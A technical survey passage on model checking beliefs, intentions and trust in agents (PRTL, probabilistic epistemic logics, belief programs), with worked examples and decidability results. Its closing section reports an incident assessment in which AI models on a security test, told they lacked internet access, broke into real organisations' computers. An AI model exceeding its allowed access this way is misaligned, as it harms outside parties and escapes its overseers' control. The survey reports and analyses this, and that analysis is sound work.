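The group does not appear to have released a general tool. In May 2014, a year after the article appeared, Fisher told MIRI that they still aimed to develop and extend their theoretical work on combined model checking. That November, in *A roadmap to pervasive systems verification*, Konur and Fisher again listed the method as theoretical work. They wrote that they verified each aspect of a system separately and hoped to combine the results later. The website of the VPS project, *Verifying Interoperability Requirements in Pervasive Systems*, which funded the 2009 report,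 lists papers but no combined checker. This is weak evidence, since the list also omits the 2013 article. The earlier program by Franceschet and colleagues was available for download, but it covered only two copies of CTL, without probabilities or clocks.

The Liverpool group used PRISM alone for a practical case, Scatterbox, a system that forwards messages to people when it judges that they can be interrupted. It judges this from location sensors and the user's calendar, and it can be wrong. Konur and Fisher describe a model that stores both the user's true state, intr, and the system's belief about it, B_intr. The formula □(B_intr = intr) means that the belief is always correct. With a variable for each belief, an ordinary probabilistic checker can measure how often the system is mistaken, which was not possible with the submarine model. However, the modeller has to decide in advance which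 beliefs to include, and the agent has no beliefs about the future or about its own beliefs.

*Probabilistic Timed ATL* (Jamroga, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2025) recently returned to the idea of joining existing tools. It combines PRISM with IMITATOR, a checker for timed systems, and reports encouraging results on a benchmark whose size can be varied. Its logic covers probability, continuous time and strategic ability, meaning what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do. The same researchers have also defined a related logic, PSTCTL, for agents that act asynchronously. To check Fisher's requirement with such a tool, a designer would still have to supply the robot's beliefs and intentions, most simply as labels on the states.

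## A logic of trust between people and robots

In the five-state model of Fisher's robot, the belief arrows stay the same whatever the robot has heard. A modeller can instead work out what an agent believes, and how strongly, from everything the agent has observed. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) does this in probabilistic rational temporal logic (PRTL), which has operators for belief, goals, intention, probability and time. Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) had published a shorter version under the same title, which did not cover beliefs about other agents' beliefs.

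PRTL also has operators for trust, because its designers wanted to help people judge how far to rely on a robot. They cite a fatal crash of a Tesla on autopilot, which they attribute to the driver relying too much on the system. They take their notion of trust from Falcone and Castelfranchi, who hold that trusting someone with a task involves believing that they are able (competence) and willing (disposition) to do it.

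### A game between Alice and Bob

The underlying model is a stochastic game with a finite set of states. In each state, all agents choose their actions at the same time, and the combination of actions determines the probabilities of the next state. With only one agent, the game is an MDP. Agents can also take turns if all but one of them do nothing at each step.

The running example is a game about money. Alice starts with $10 and Bob with $5. Alice can hold on to her money or invest it with Bob, who turns the combined $15 into $40. Bob then either shares the $40 equally or keeps all of it. The table gives Alice's final amount first:

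| | Bob shares | Bob keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Alice invests | 20, 20 | 0, 40 |
| Alice withholds | 10, 5 | 10, 5 |

Bob earns more by keeping the money, so if Alice expects him to follow his own interest, she doesn't invest. Both then end up with less than if she had invested and he had shared. But Huang and Kwiatkowska point out that most people in experiments do invest. One explanation is that Bob also values Alice's trust. The roboticist Benjamin Kuipers represented this by adding 5 to Bob's payoff for sharing and subtracting 20 for keeping, which makes sharing worth 25 to him and keeping worth 20. Huang and colleagues instead model the beliefs and intentions that lead Bob to share.

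### Changing one's mind as a move

Each agent has a set of goals and a single intention. Goals are general attitudes that rarely change. Alice is either active, meaning she wants to invest, or passive. Bob is either an investor, who cares about long-term profit, or an opportunist. An intention is a strategy for acting. An active Alice invests with probability 0.9 and a passive one with probability 0.3, while Bob can intend either to share or to keep.

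The game therefore has physical moves, which are actions such as investing, and mental moves, which change only an agent's goals or intention. In the example, both agents settle their goals, Alice acts, Bob forms his intention, and then Bob acts.

The modeller distinguishes between an agent's legal intentions, which are all those open to it in a given state, and its possible intentions, which are those it might adopt given what has happened so far. Sharing is a legal intention for Bob even if he is an opportunist, but an opportunist never adopts it. An investor intends to share if he is more than 70% sure that Alice is active, and otherwise intends to keep. Such conditions are guards, like those in a Gwendolen plan, but written as PRTL formulas. With them, the modeller doesn't have to write out Bob's intention for every possible history, which would be impractical if the two played repeatedly.

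### Probabilities for what others have in mind

Neither player can see the other's goals or intention. Each knows its own, sees both players' latest actions, and remembers everything it has seen. To draw conclusions from these observations, a player needs initial expectations about the other's mental moves. A preference function gives these expectations as probabilities. Despite its name, the function doesn't describe what the player wants.

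| Who expects it | What they expect | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | Alice is active | 2/3 |
| Alice | Bob is an investor | 1/2 |
| Alice | If Bob is an investor, he will intend to share | 3/4 |
| Alice | If Bob is an opportunist, he will intend to share | 0 |

Rao and Georgeff's semantics uses accessibility relations for this purpose, but they carry no information about how likely each world is. Huang and colleagues wanted to express degrees of trust, such as 99% trust in a driverless taxi. They also needed a way to settle mental moves, which are open choices like those in an MDP, before they could calculate the probability of an outcome. Strategies settle the physical choices, and preference functions settle the mental ones. Another option was to rank all possible histories by plausibility, but there can be infinitely many, whereas a preference function needs only one distribution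 for each state.

An agent's belief is then a conditional probability. The agent considers every history that would have produced exactly what it has observed, and weights each by its probability under the preference functions and the rules of the game. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each new observation.

Suppose Alice has invested. Before Bob acts, she gives a probability of 1/2 to his being an investor. If he then keeps the money, her belief falls to

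(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/5

The numerator is the probability that Bob is an investor and keeps the money, and the denominator is the total probability that he keeps it. If he shares, her belief that he is an investor rises to 1, because she thinks an opportunist would never share.

Bob's belief that Alice is active also changes. It starts at 2/3, which is below his threshold of 0.7. When Alice invests, it rises to 6/7, so if Bob is an investor, he forms the intention to share.

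The two players can assign different probabilities to the same outcome. Suppose Alice is active and Bob is an investor, and each knows only their own goals. At the start, Alice assigns a probability of about 0.34 to both players ending up with $20, and Bob assigns 0.7. Someone who knew both players' goals and Bob's rule would assign 0.9.

### Reading the operators

In the formulas below, the names in brackets show whose attitude an operator describes. "Goal" replaces the authors' letter G, which here means "always".

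| Formula | In words |
|---|---|
| B(Alice)≥0.5 investor | Alice is at least 50% sure that Bob is an investor |
| Goal(Alice) P≤0.9[F invest] | Whatever goals Alice may now adopt, the probability that she will invest is at most 90% |
| I(Bob) P≥1[F share] | Whatever intention Bob may now adopt, he will share with probability 1 |
| C(Bob) P≥1[F share] | Bob has a legal intention with which he will share with probability 1 |
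| CT(Alice, Bob)≥0.9 F share | Alice has at least 90% trust in Bob's ability to share |
| DT(Alice, Bob)≥0.9 F share | Alice has at least 90% trust in Bob's willingness to share |
| ST(Alice, Bob)≥0.9 F share | Alice needs Bob if sharing is to be at least 90% likely |
| WT(Alice, Bob)≥ F share | Alice expects relying on Bob to be at least as good for this purpose as changing her own intention |

Operators can also be nested. For example, B(Bob)≥0.7 DT(Alice, Bob)≥0.5 F share means that Bob is at least 70% sure that Alice has at least 50% trust in his willingness to share. A robot could use such a formula as a guard, helping a person only if it believes that the person trusts it enough to accept help.

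The formula I(Bob) φ means that φ holds after any intention Bob might adopt, even if φ is only a side effect, whereas the intention operators of earlier logics express what an agent intends. If the dentist's patient is bound to adopt the intention of having a filling, and fillings always hurt, then I(patient) AF filled and I(patient) AF pain are both true. To express what an agent intends, a modeller can label each state with the agent's current intention and refer to the label.

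The trust operators are weighted averages. For each history that Alice considers possible, competence trust takes the probability that Bob shares under his best legal intention, and disposition trust takes the probability under his worst possible one. Alice's beliefs provide the weights. After she has invested, the figures are:

| | Her belief | Best legal intention | Worst possible intention | Her own expectation |
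|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is an investor | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Bob is an opportunist | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 1 | 1/2 | 3/8 |

Alice's trust in Bob's competence is therefore 1, and her trust in his disposition is 1/2. Her plain belief that he will share is only 3/8, because she underestimates how reliably investors share.

Alice's trust in Bob's disposition is oddly higher than her belief that he will share, because disposition trust depends on Bob's real rule for forming intentions, which she cannot see. If Bob secretly changed his rule so that even an investor always kept the money, her trust would drop to 0 without her learning anything. It would also drop to 0 if an investor formed the intention to share 99% of the time and the intention to keep 1% of the time, because the definition uses only the worst intention that has any chance of forming. Huang and colleagues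 discuss an alternative based on Alice's own preference function, which would give 3/8 here. They keep the first definition because the alternative would require preferences about preferences when one agent has beliefs about another's trust. They advise modellers to give agents rules with few or no random choices.

The definition of strong dependence has a flaw. It should cover two situations: Bob can make an outcome likely enough when it otherwise would not be, or he can spoil an outcome that is otherwise likely enough. The formula for the second situation is B(Alice)≥q φ ∧ ¬CT(Alice, Bob)≥q φ. This cannot be true as long as Bob's present intention is legal, because his best legal intention is at least as good as his present one. If Alice is sure that Bob intends to share, she does not count as dependent on him, although he could still change his mind and keep everything. The paper's alternative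 definition without probabilities avoids this by requiring Bob to have one legal intention that makes the outcome impossible for Alice and another that lets her achieve it.

PRTL can also describe trust that is too high. Huang and Kwiatkowska suggest comparing Alice's trust in Bob with an agency's rating of him. If the model includes the machine itself, a designer can compare a person's belief directly with the real probability:

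B(driver)≥0.99 G safe ∧ P≤0.9[G safe]

This describes a driver who is at least 99% sure that the car will stay safe when the probability is at most 90%.

### Why no algorithm can check every formula

Model checking PRTL is undecidable. The proof uses probabilistic automata, which read a word letter by letter. Each letter moves the automaton from state to state with fixed probabilities. No algorithm can determine, for every such automaton and every threshold q, whether some word leaves it in an accepting state with probability at least q.

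Huang and colleagues turn the automaton into a model with one agent. At each step, the model draws a letter at random and the automaton moves accordingly. The agent sees the letters but not the automaton's state. Since every letter is equally likely in every state, the draw gives no information about the state. The agent's belief that the automaton is in an accepting state is therefore the probability that the word so far leads to one. The formula EF B≥q accepting is true if and only if some word leads to an accepting state with probability at least q, so a model checker for PRTL would decide whether such a word exists, which no algorithm can do.

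If the belief arrows are fixed, a checker can label each of the finitely many states. Here, each longer word may lead to a new degree of belief, so there may be infinitely many degrees to consider. The proof needs no goals, intentions or second agent.

Guards cause the same difficulty. A guard might let an agent adopt an intention only when its belief reaches q, as when a robot intends to reply only once it is 80% sure of a request. No algorithm can determine, for every model with such a guard, whether the agent might ever form the intention.

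### Three parts of the logic that can be checked

Huang and colleagues identify three fragments of PRTL for which model checking is decidable:

| Fragment | What it keeps | What it gives up | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPRTL | Guards, several agents, beliefs about beliefs | Operators without a time limit, such as "always" | At most exponential time, but PSPACE-hard |
| PRTL₁ | "Always" and "until" without a time limit | Guards, beliefs about beliefs, belief or trust inside P, most gradual learning | PSPACE-complete |
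| PQRTL₁ | Belief or trust inside P | Guards, degrees of belief, all but one form of requirement | Polynomial time |

In BPRTL, every formula covers only a fixed number of future steps, so only finitely many histories matter. The algorithm builds a larger model in which each state includes everything the agents have observed so far. It can then evaluate beliefs state by state and label the states as a PCTL checker would. The larger model grows exponentially with the number of steps, but for a fixed formula the procedure takes polynomial time.

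PRTL₁ can describe long-run behaviour, but it requires an agent's belief formulas to have the same truth values at any two points in a run where the agent considers the same states possible. This severe restriction excludes many agents that gain or lose confidence gradually. Suppose that Alice and Bob play repeatedly, their goals never change, and Bob always keeps the money. Alice's belief that he is an investor falls from 1/2 to 1/5 and then to 1/17, although she never rules it out. The formula B(Alice)≥0.1 investor is true after the first round and false after the second, so PRTL₁ cannot handle it in this model.

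PQRTL₁ covers requirements of this form, where φ must stay true once it has become true:

AG(φ → P≥q[F B(robot)≥1 φ])

If φ is "requested", this means that whenever someone has made a request, there is a probability of at least q that the robot will eventually become certain of it. The algorithm runs two copies of the model side by side with the same observations, and φ never becomes true in the second. If the first copy enters a part of the model where φ is true, and the second can produce the same observations forever with the same probabilities, the robot will never become certain. Polynomial-time methods exist for finding such parts and comparing the probabilities. A designer could also replace belief with trust, to check whether a person will eventually trust a robot completely.

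All these results assume that an agent's mental state determines its next action. Alice violates this assumption because she sometimes withholds even when she is active. Huang and colleagues say that they can easily adapt the results to agents like her.

### Deadlines in steps, with intentions held fixed

PRTL can express a version of Fisher's requirement that includes 80% both as a frequency and as a degree of belief. In a state where someone has just asked, a designer would check:

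P≥0.8[F≤30 (B(robot)≥0.8 requested ∧ I(robot) replying)]

Here "replying" labels the states in which the robot's current intention is to reply. The formula means that there is at least an 80% probability that within 30 steps the robot reaches a point where it is at least 80% sure of the request and the only intention it might adopt next is to reply. The formula belongs to BPRTL, which, according to the paper, can be extended with step limits of this kind.

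Time is measured in steps, not seconds, so the result depends on the step length, as it did in the five-state model. The step length also affects how much computation is needed. If the robot hears either something or nothing at each step, it has 2³⁰ possible histories after 30 steps of one second, which is more than a billion. With three steps of ten seconds, it has eight.

A less obvious limitation is that PRTL's temporal operators cover only futures in which nobody changes their goals or intention. In the formula above, the robot keeps its present intention, say to listen, throughout the 30 steps, and I(robot) then describes what it might adopt next. If the robot has to form another intention first, such as turning down a radio so that it can hear, the formula does not account for it. Putting AG in front would not extend the formula to a whole day of requests, because AG covers only runs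 in which the robot never changes its intention, and so never goes from listening to replying.

### Where the probabilities would come from

The authors chose the preference functions in the trust game themselves. For real people, they suggest basing them on past experience, personal preferences and social norms, or using equal probabilities when nothing is known. Small differences in these values can change a decision. With a threshold of 0.7, an investor shares after Alice invests only if his initial belief that she is active was above 7/16 (about 0.44), so he shares if it was 0.45 but keeps everything if it was 0.43.

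Huang and colleagues hope that "trust sensors", which estimate a person's trust from signals such as brain activity and skin conductance, will provide preferences and help to validate models. *Measuring Human's Trust in Robots in Real-time During Human-Robot Interaction* (Alzahrani, 2025) combines physiological signals with analysis of behaviour and cultural factors. But measuring a person's trust in a robot at one moment is not enough to construct a preference function, which specifies what the person expects of the robot's goals and intentions in every state of the model. Many different preference functions could produce the same level of trust.

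*Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measures how often one AI agent checks another's answers when each check costs a coin and an unnoticed mistake can be fatal. Agents checked a partner with a reliable record far less often than one with no history, but a single early failure largely prevented this drop in checking. A modeller could turn such choices into probabilities. For example, if a check cost 1 coin and an unnoticed mistake cost 20, an agent that skipped the check to save money would be acting as if its partner was right more than 95% of the time.

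Alice's preference functions would make her far more forgiving. Once Bob has shared, she is certain that he is an investor. If goals never change, nothing he does later can alter her certainty, because she now gives zero probability to his being an opportunist, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. Bob could keep the money in each of the next ten rounds, and Alice would still believe with probability 3/4 that he will share in the eleventh. A modeller who wants Alice to learn from Bob's later choices must give opportunists at least a small chance of sharing.

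### From the logic to working tools

Both versions of the paper leave a tool to future work, and the 2019 version proposes starting with BPRTL. No model checker for PRTL appears to have followed. Olejnik's 2022 Oxford doctoral thesis, *Modelling human-like decision making and social trust using probabilistic programming*, instead develops a related kind of game and a program that simulates it. The game's agents usually choose what is best for them but can make mistakes as people do, and they take one another's emotions into account.

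The program can also infer agents' characteristics from data, which partly answers the question of where the probabilities come from. In an experiment where people played the trust game against a bot, the program predicted their behaviour as well as the best existing methods did, and sometimes better. The software is available as the package *webppl cognitive agents*, with separate files for simulation and inference. A simulation can show how often trust develops in the runs it samples, but unlike a model checker, it does not prove that a requirement holds.

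Drawel, Bentahar and Qu (2020), in *Computationally Grounded Quantitative Trust with Time*, used a different logic of trust, a branching-time logic to which they added degrees of trust. They implemented a new model-checking algorithm for it and tested the algorithm on a health-care scenario. Bentahar, Drawel and Sadiki (2022), in *Quantitative Group Trust*, extended the approach to trust within groups. They translate each problem into one that an existing algorithm can solve.

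Huang and colleagues also propose letting agents forget. People tend to remember recent experiences better than old ones, and if agents discarded old observations, checking would become decidable. Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for a related logic in *Verification of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems with Forgetful Strategies*. They study what groups of agents with incomplete information can achieve if they choose their actions without remembering the past. Model checking then takes at most exponential time, even when agents choose at random. How much an agent can safely forget depends on the task. Fisher's robot could recognise a request from the last 30 seconds of sound, but Alice needs to remember what Bob did with her money last time.

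## Agents that reason with their own probabilities

How much an agent remembers also affects how sure it can be. Suppose that a delivery robot has to take a lift, and its designer requires that it never enter unless it is at least 95% sure that the doors are open:

AG(enter → B≥0.95 open)

The 95% is the robot's own degree of belief, which depends on what it has observed. If the robot remembers everything it has observed, no algorithm can check requirements of this kind in every model.

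### Adding probability to knowledge

In *Reasoning about knowledge and probability*, Fagin and Halpern (1994) extended a Kripke structure for knowledge by giving each agent a probability distribution in each state. Formulas compare weighted sums of an agent's probabilities with a number (Pacuit and Sack, *Reasoning with Probabilities*, slides). One such formula is P(open) ≥ 0.95. Another is P(open) − 2P(shut) ≥ 0, which means that the agent considers the door at least twice as likely to be open as shut.

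The logic allows many relations between an agent's probabilities and its knowledge. *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* (2019) restates three conditions that Fagin and Halpern considered:

- Consistency: an agent gives probability only to states that it considers possible.
- Objectivity: all agents have the same distribution in any given state.
- State-determined probability: an agent has the same distribution in all the states it considers possible.

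Without consistency, the robot could be 95% sure of something it knows to be false. Objectivity would be wrong for a robot and a lift controller, because the controller has a sensor in the doors. The third condition ensures that the robot knows how sure it is, and it can fail when someone's choice has no known probability. Suppose an engineer has either repaired the doors, so they open 99% of the time, or left them faulty, so they open half the time. A robot with no probability for the engineer's choice considers both distributions possible. It therefore does not know whether it is 95% sure that the doors will open, so its program cannot use that as a test.

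Being 100% sure is also weaker than knowing. The robot behind the glass door in the first example assigns probability 1 to arriving but does not know that it will arrive, because it waits forever in some possible run.

### The latest reading or the whole history

*Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, by Ron van der Meyden and Manas Patra, derives an agent's probabilities from a Markov chain in which the agent sees only part of each state. As in PRTL, a belief is a probability conditional on the agent's observations, but the starting probabilities come from the chain instead of preference functions.

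The result depends on what the agent remembers. Under the clock semantics, it knows the time and its current observation. Under perfect recall, it also remembers all its earlier observations. Suppose that the lift doors are equally likely to be open or shut and stay as they are while the robot takes several camera readings, each of which is right with probability 0.8:

| Readings so far | Belief that the doors are open, clock semantics | Belief that the doors are open, perfect recall |
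|---|---|---|
| open | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| open, open | 0.8 | 0.941 |
| open, open, open | 0.8 | 0.985 |
| open, open, open, shut | 0.2 | 0.941 |

A robot that enters after three "open" readings in a row meets the requirement under perfect recall. It fails under the clock semantics, because one reading can never make it more than 80% sure. Perfect recall also assumes the robot remembers every observation, whether or not its program stores them.

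### How two states can record an endless history

Now suppose the robot cannot see the doors but can see a green light and a red light. At each step, one of the lights flashes at random. When the green light flashes, closed doors open with probability 1/2 and open doors stay open. When the red light flashes, open doors close with probability 1/2 and closed doors stay closed. The doors start closed.

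If the robot's belief that the doors are open is x, a green flash changes it to (1 + x)/2 and a red flash changes it to x/2. Starting from 0, the sequence green, red, green changes the belief to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.625. In binary, 0.625 is 0.101, which lists the flashes from latest to earliest, with 1 for green and 0 for red. Any two different sequences that begin with green produce different degrees of belief. The doors have only two states, but the robot's belief records every flash it has seen, and this record grows forever, so labelling a finite set of states no longer works.

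For this lift the answer is still easy to find, since five green flashes in a row always make the robot more than 95% sure. Van der Meyden and Patra prove that, with more states and lights, no algorithm can decide for every model whether EF(B>c p) is true under perfect recall. They reduce from the same problem about probabilistic automata that Huang and colleagues later used for PRTL, treating the flashes as the automaton's letters. The smallest automata for which they found this problem directly stated to be undecidable in the literature had 25 states.

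The lift requirement has the same difficulty. It fails exactly when the robot can enter while assigning a probability above 0.05 to the doors being shut, written EF(enter ∧ B>0.05 shut). If "enter" is true in every state, this formula is equivalent to the one in the theorem.

Two restrictions make the problem decidable again. One is to drop degrees of belief, since model checking knowledge and time under perfect recall is decidable. With a single agent, this is because the checker needs to track only the set of states the agent considers possible, and a finite model has finitely many such sets. The other is to limit the temporal operators to a fixed number of steps ahead, as the implementations that van der Meyden and Patra mention do.

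The polynomial bound that Konur and colleagues obtained for PCTL with knowledge does not conflict with this, because the probabilities in their logic describe how the world behaves and the accessibility relations for knowledge are fixed in advance.

### When the robot knows only the time

Under the clock semantics, the history no longer accumulates, but there is another difficulty. If a robot sees nothing and knows only how many steps have passed, the probability it assigns to the doors being open at step n is the probability that the Markov chain has them open at that step. These probabilities form a linear recurrence sequence, in which each term is a fixed combination of a fixed number of earlier terms, as in the Fibonacci numbers.

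To decide whether the robot is ever exactly 95% sure, a checker would have to decide whether such a sequence, minus 0.95, ever reaches zero. This is the Skolem Problem, which mathematicians have studied since the 1930s. Deciding whether the robot is ever more than 95% sure is a version of the related Positivity Problem. *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (November 2026) describes the decidability of the Skolem Problem as still open.

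Whether the problem is known to be decidable depends on the order of the sequence, the number of earlier terms used to compute each new one. According to *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026), the problem is decidable up to order 4 and open from order 5. Bacik dealt with the last case of order 4, which concerns certain sequences of algebraic numbers, in *Completing the picture for the Skolem Problem on order-4 linear recurrence sequences* (2025). According to *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (2026), proving that there are no "large zeros" would show that the problem is decidable in general. For the robot that sees nothing, a model with k states gives a sequence of order at most k, so "exactly 95% sure" is decidable with up to four states.

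The open cases matter less in practice than this suggests. If the probability that the doors are open settles towards 0.9, then from some step onwards it stays below 0.95, and a checker has to examine only the steps before that. The hard case is a probability that settles towards exactly 0.95, because it may keep crossing the threshold by smaller and smaller amounts. Beauquier, Rabinovich and Slissenko proved in 2006 that a logic of this kind is decidable if one excludes an arbitrarily small set of thresholds. A designer who runs into a hard case could therefore try 0.951 instead. Their logic covers only overall probabilities, not those an agent assigns based on its observations, but van der Meyden and Patra announced an extension to agents under the clock semantics.

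The clock semantics becomes undecidable if formulas can multiply probabilities from different times. Comparing probabilities across time is useful in computer security, for example, where a designer may want to show that an eavesdropper is no surer of a password after watching an exchange than before.

The proof uses a fixed Markov chain with four states and an agent that sees nothing. One weighted sum of the agent's probabilities, x(t), equals 2⁻ᵗ at every step t, and another, w(t), equals t·2⁻ᵗ. With these, a formula can encode any polynomial equation over the natural numbers. For m² = 2n² + 1, it states that there are times s and t such that:

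w(s)²x(t)² − 2x(s)²w(t)² − x(s)²x(t)² = 0

Every term contains the factor 2⁻²ˢ⁻²ᵗ, so the formula is true exactly when s² = 2t² + 1 for some s and t, such as s = 3 and t = 2. A model checker for such formulas would solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to find a method for deciding whether any given equation of this kind has a solution. Matiyasevich proved that no such method exists.

### Being sure and being right

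Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, prove a simple relation between how sure an agent is of a condition when it acts and how often the condition then holds. A robot may be 95% sure that the lift doors are open whenever it enters, but its passengers care how often they are open. In the paper's example, two agents, Alice and Bob, should fire at the same time, but each message between them is lost with probability 0.1. Alice sends Bob two messages and then fires whatever happens. Bob fires if he receives at least one of them, and in the meantime sends Alice a "Yes" or a "No".

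| What Alice receives | Probability | Her belief that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.891 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.009 | 0 |

When Alice fires, Bob also fires with probability 0.99. In 89.1% of the cases in which she fires, she is certain that he will too. In another 10%, she believes this with probability 0.99, and in the remaining 0.9%, she is certain that he will not. Her average degree of belief when she fires is therefore 0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99, the same as the probability that he fires when she does. Zamir and Moses prove that these two numbers are always equal if, given what the agent knows, its decision to act is independent of the condition, which here is that Bob fires.

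For the lift, this means a robot that is at least 95% sure every time it enters will find the doors open at least 95% of the time. The reverse does not hold. A robot that is 94.9% sure on 98% of its entries and certain on the other 2% finds the doors open about 95% of the time, but it nearly always fails the requirement to be at least 95% sure. Zamir and Moses also show that enough reliability guarantees strong beliefs on most entries. For example, if the doors are open on 99.75% of entries, the robot is at least 95% sure on at least 95% of entries.

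The theorem assumes that the agent calculates its beliefs from the true probabilities, but a real robot has only its designer's estimates of how accurate its sensors are.

### A robot that looks for coffee

In a belief program, every test refers to the robot's degrees of belief. Belle and Levesque proposed such programs in 2015 as an extension of Golog, a language for high-level robot control. A programmer can satisfy the lift requirement by putting the test "B(open) ≥ 0.95" before the action of entering. Verification must still establish whether the robot ever enters the lift, and whether the doors are open when it does.

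Liu and Lakemeyer (2022), in *On the Verification of Belief Programs*, give such programs a modal logic with operators for what holds after an action and for how strongly the robot believes something. Their example is a robot on a line, with coffee at position 2:

```
while B(position = 2) < 1:
    while Conf(position, 0.5) <= 0.5:
        sense for coffee
    move 1 unit east
```

Conf(position, 0.5) is the robot's degree of belief that it is within half a unit of its average estimate of its position. The logic describes the world separately from the robot's beliefs about it, and here the two differ:

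| | In the world | In the robot's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 0 or further west | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| An attempt to move 1 unit | Succeeds with probability 0.5 | The same |
| Sensor reports coffee at position 2 | With probability 0.8 | Always |
| Sensor reports coffee at position 1 or 3 | With probability 0.1 | Never |

The robot first tries to move, and then uses its sensor. Its beliefs develop as follows:

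| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| After trying to move | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| If the sensor then reports coffee | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| If the sensor then reports no coffee | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

In *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque had shown how to derive the effects of moving and sensing on a robot's beliefs. A move shifts probability from one position to another. After a sensor report, the robot applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each position by the chance of getting that report there and then dividing each product by their total. For a report of coffee, the products are 1/4 × 0, 1/2 × 0 and 1/4 × 1, so all the probability goes to position 2. With the sensor's true error rates, the products would be 0, 0.05 and 0.2, and the robot would be 80% sure that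 it is at position 2.

Liu and Lakemeyer write requirements in a version of PCTL whose basic statements are about the robot's beliefs. One of their examples is:

P≥0.05[F≤2 B(position = 2) = 1]

This means that, with a probability of at least 5%, the robot becomes certain within two steps that it has reached the coffee. The 5% and the two steps describe what happens in the world, while the certainty describes what the robot believes. If the robot starts at 0, it reaches position 1 with probability 0.5, and the sensor then wrongly reports coffee with probability 0.1. The robot therefore has a 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 probability of becoming certain that it is at position 2 when it is at position 1. This meets the requirement from 0, but the requirement fails because it must hold for every possible starting position, and from −1 the robot cannot get close enough in one move for its sensor to report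 coffee.

Liu and Lakemeyer also ask whether it is almost certain that the robot will eventually believe it has reached the coffee. They do not answer this for the program here, but a short calculation shows that it is not. The robot alternates between moving and sensing until its sensor reports coffee. It passes position 1 without such a report with probability 9/11, position 2 with probability 1/9, and position 3 with probability 9/11. The sensor never reports coffee beyond position 3, so a robot that passes all three positions without a report continues forever.

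| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Certain it is at the coffee, and right | 0.727 |
| Certain it is at the coffee, but wrong | 0.198 |
| Never certain | 0.074 |

The answer is therefore no. When the robot becomes certain, its average belief is 1, but it is right only about 79% of the time. This mismatch arises because the robot has the wrong model of its sensor, so the theorem of Zamir and Moses does not apply.

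To repair the program, the programmer would have to correct the robot's beliefs about its sensor and also lower the threshold from 1 to, say, 0.95. With the threshold at 1, the outer loop would never end even if those beliefs were correct, because position 1 can also produce a report of coffee, so the robot would never be completely certain.

The program's behaviour also depends on whether the definition of confidence includes both ends of the interval. One footnote in the paper includes them, as the calculation above does, but another excludes them. If they are excluded, a robot that starts at 0 has a confidence of zero, senses for coffee, learns nothing, and repeats this forever without moving.

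### Which belief programs a computer can check

Liu and Lakemeyer looked for restrictions on the robot's actions that would make verification decidable for requirements without a time limit. They call an action's effects or probabilities context-free if they do not depend on the current state, and its effects local if they can depend on the state only in a limited way.

| Effects of actions | Probabilities of outcomes | Verification |
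|---|---|---|
| Context-free | Unrestricted | Undecidable |
| Local | Context-free | Undecidable |
| Context-free | Context-free | Open |

Both negative results again come from probabilistic automata, but here the program chooses the letters. It keeps selecting actions until its belief that the automaton is in an accepting state reaches a threshold. (The proof of the first result uses the property that the robot reaches the threshold with probability above zero. Under the paper's own definition, this has to hold for every way of choosing the actions, although the argument needs only one. The proof works if one asks instead whether the probability is always zero.)

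The second row excludes all sensors, because a useful sensor's reports depend on the state. The history of a robot that observes nothing can still grow without limit, because the robot remembers its own actions.

Verification becomes decidable, with no restriction on the actions, if the requirement has a step limit and contains only one probability operator. The coffee robot has infinitely many possible starting positions, but within two steps they fall into only three groups: 0, −1, and everything further west. The method builds a finite POMDP for each group, which existing tools such as PRISM or Storm can check against the requirement. Liu and Lakemeyer present this as a decidability result. They leave a general algorithm for unbounded requirements to future work, and such an algorithm might not always stop.

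A designer could therefore check whether, with a given probability, the lift robot becomes 95% sure within 20 steps. But no algorithm can determine for every program whether the robot ever becomes 95% sure.

### Where intention would fit

Neither line of work has an operator for intention. Van der Meyden and Patra's logics cover knowledge, probability and time, and Liu and Lakemeyer's covers belief, probability, action and time. PRTL is unusual in combining an agent's own probabilities with its intentions. *Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic* (2026) also leaves out intention. It has operators for what each agent knows and for what holds after an action, and gives each agent its own probabilities in each state. Agents can also differ in which events they can assign a probability to, which would suit a robot that cannot assign one to the engineer's choice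 about the lift doors.

Belief programs come close to Fisher's 30-second requirement. With "requested" for the fact that someone has asked, the following formula has a step limit and only one probability operator, so it belongs to the decidable case:

P≥0.8[F≤30 B(requested) ≥ 0.8]

It covers a single request, made at the start, and does not include an intention to reply. But each state in Liu and Lakemeyer's model already contains the part of the program that the robot has yet to run. If only the reply remains, one could label the state "intends to reply", much as AJPF reads intentions from a running agent. The requirement language would need an extension to refer to this label, because its basic statements can currently only be about beliefs.

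## Learned systems whose beliefs and intentions are not written down

A checker can look up a Gwendolen agent's beliefs in its belief base, and it can tell what a belief program still has to do from its remaining steps. A large language model has no such records. It is a neural network that has learned billions of numerical settings from data, and no programmer decided which of them should stand for "someone has made a request" or "I am going to reply". Companies now let these models run commands on computers for hours at a time. In 2026 some of them did harm that was hard to judge without considering what they believed and intended.

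### An exercise on real systems

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computers. Each model was taking a security test in which it was instructed to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's machines. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

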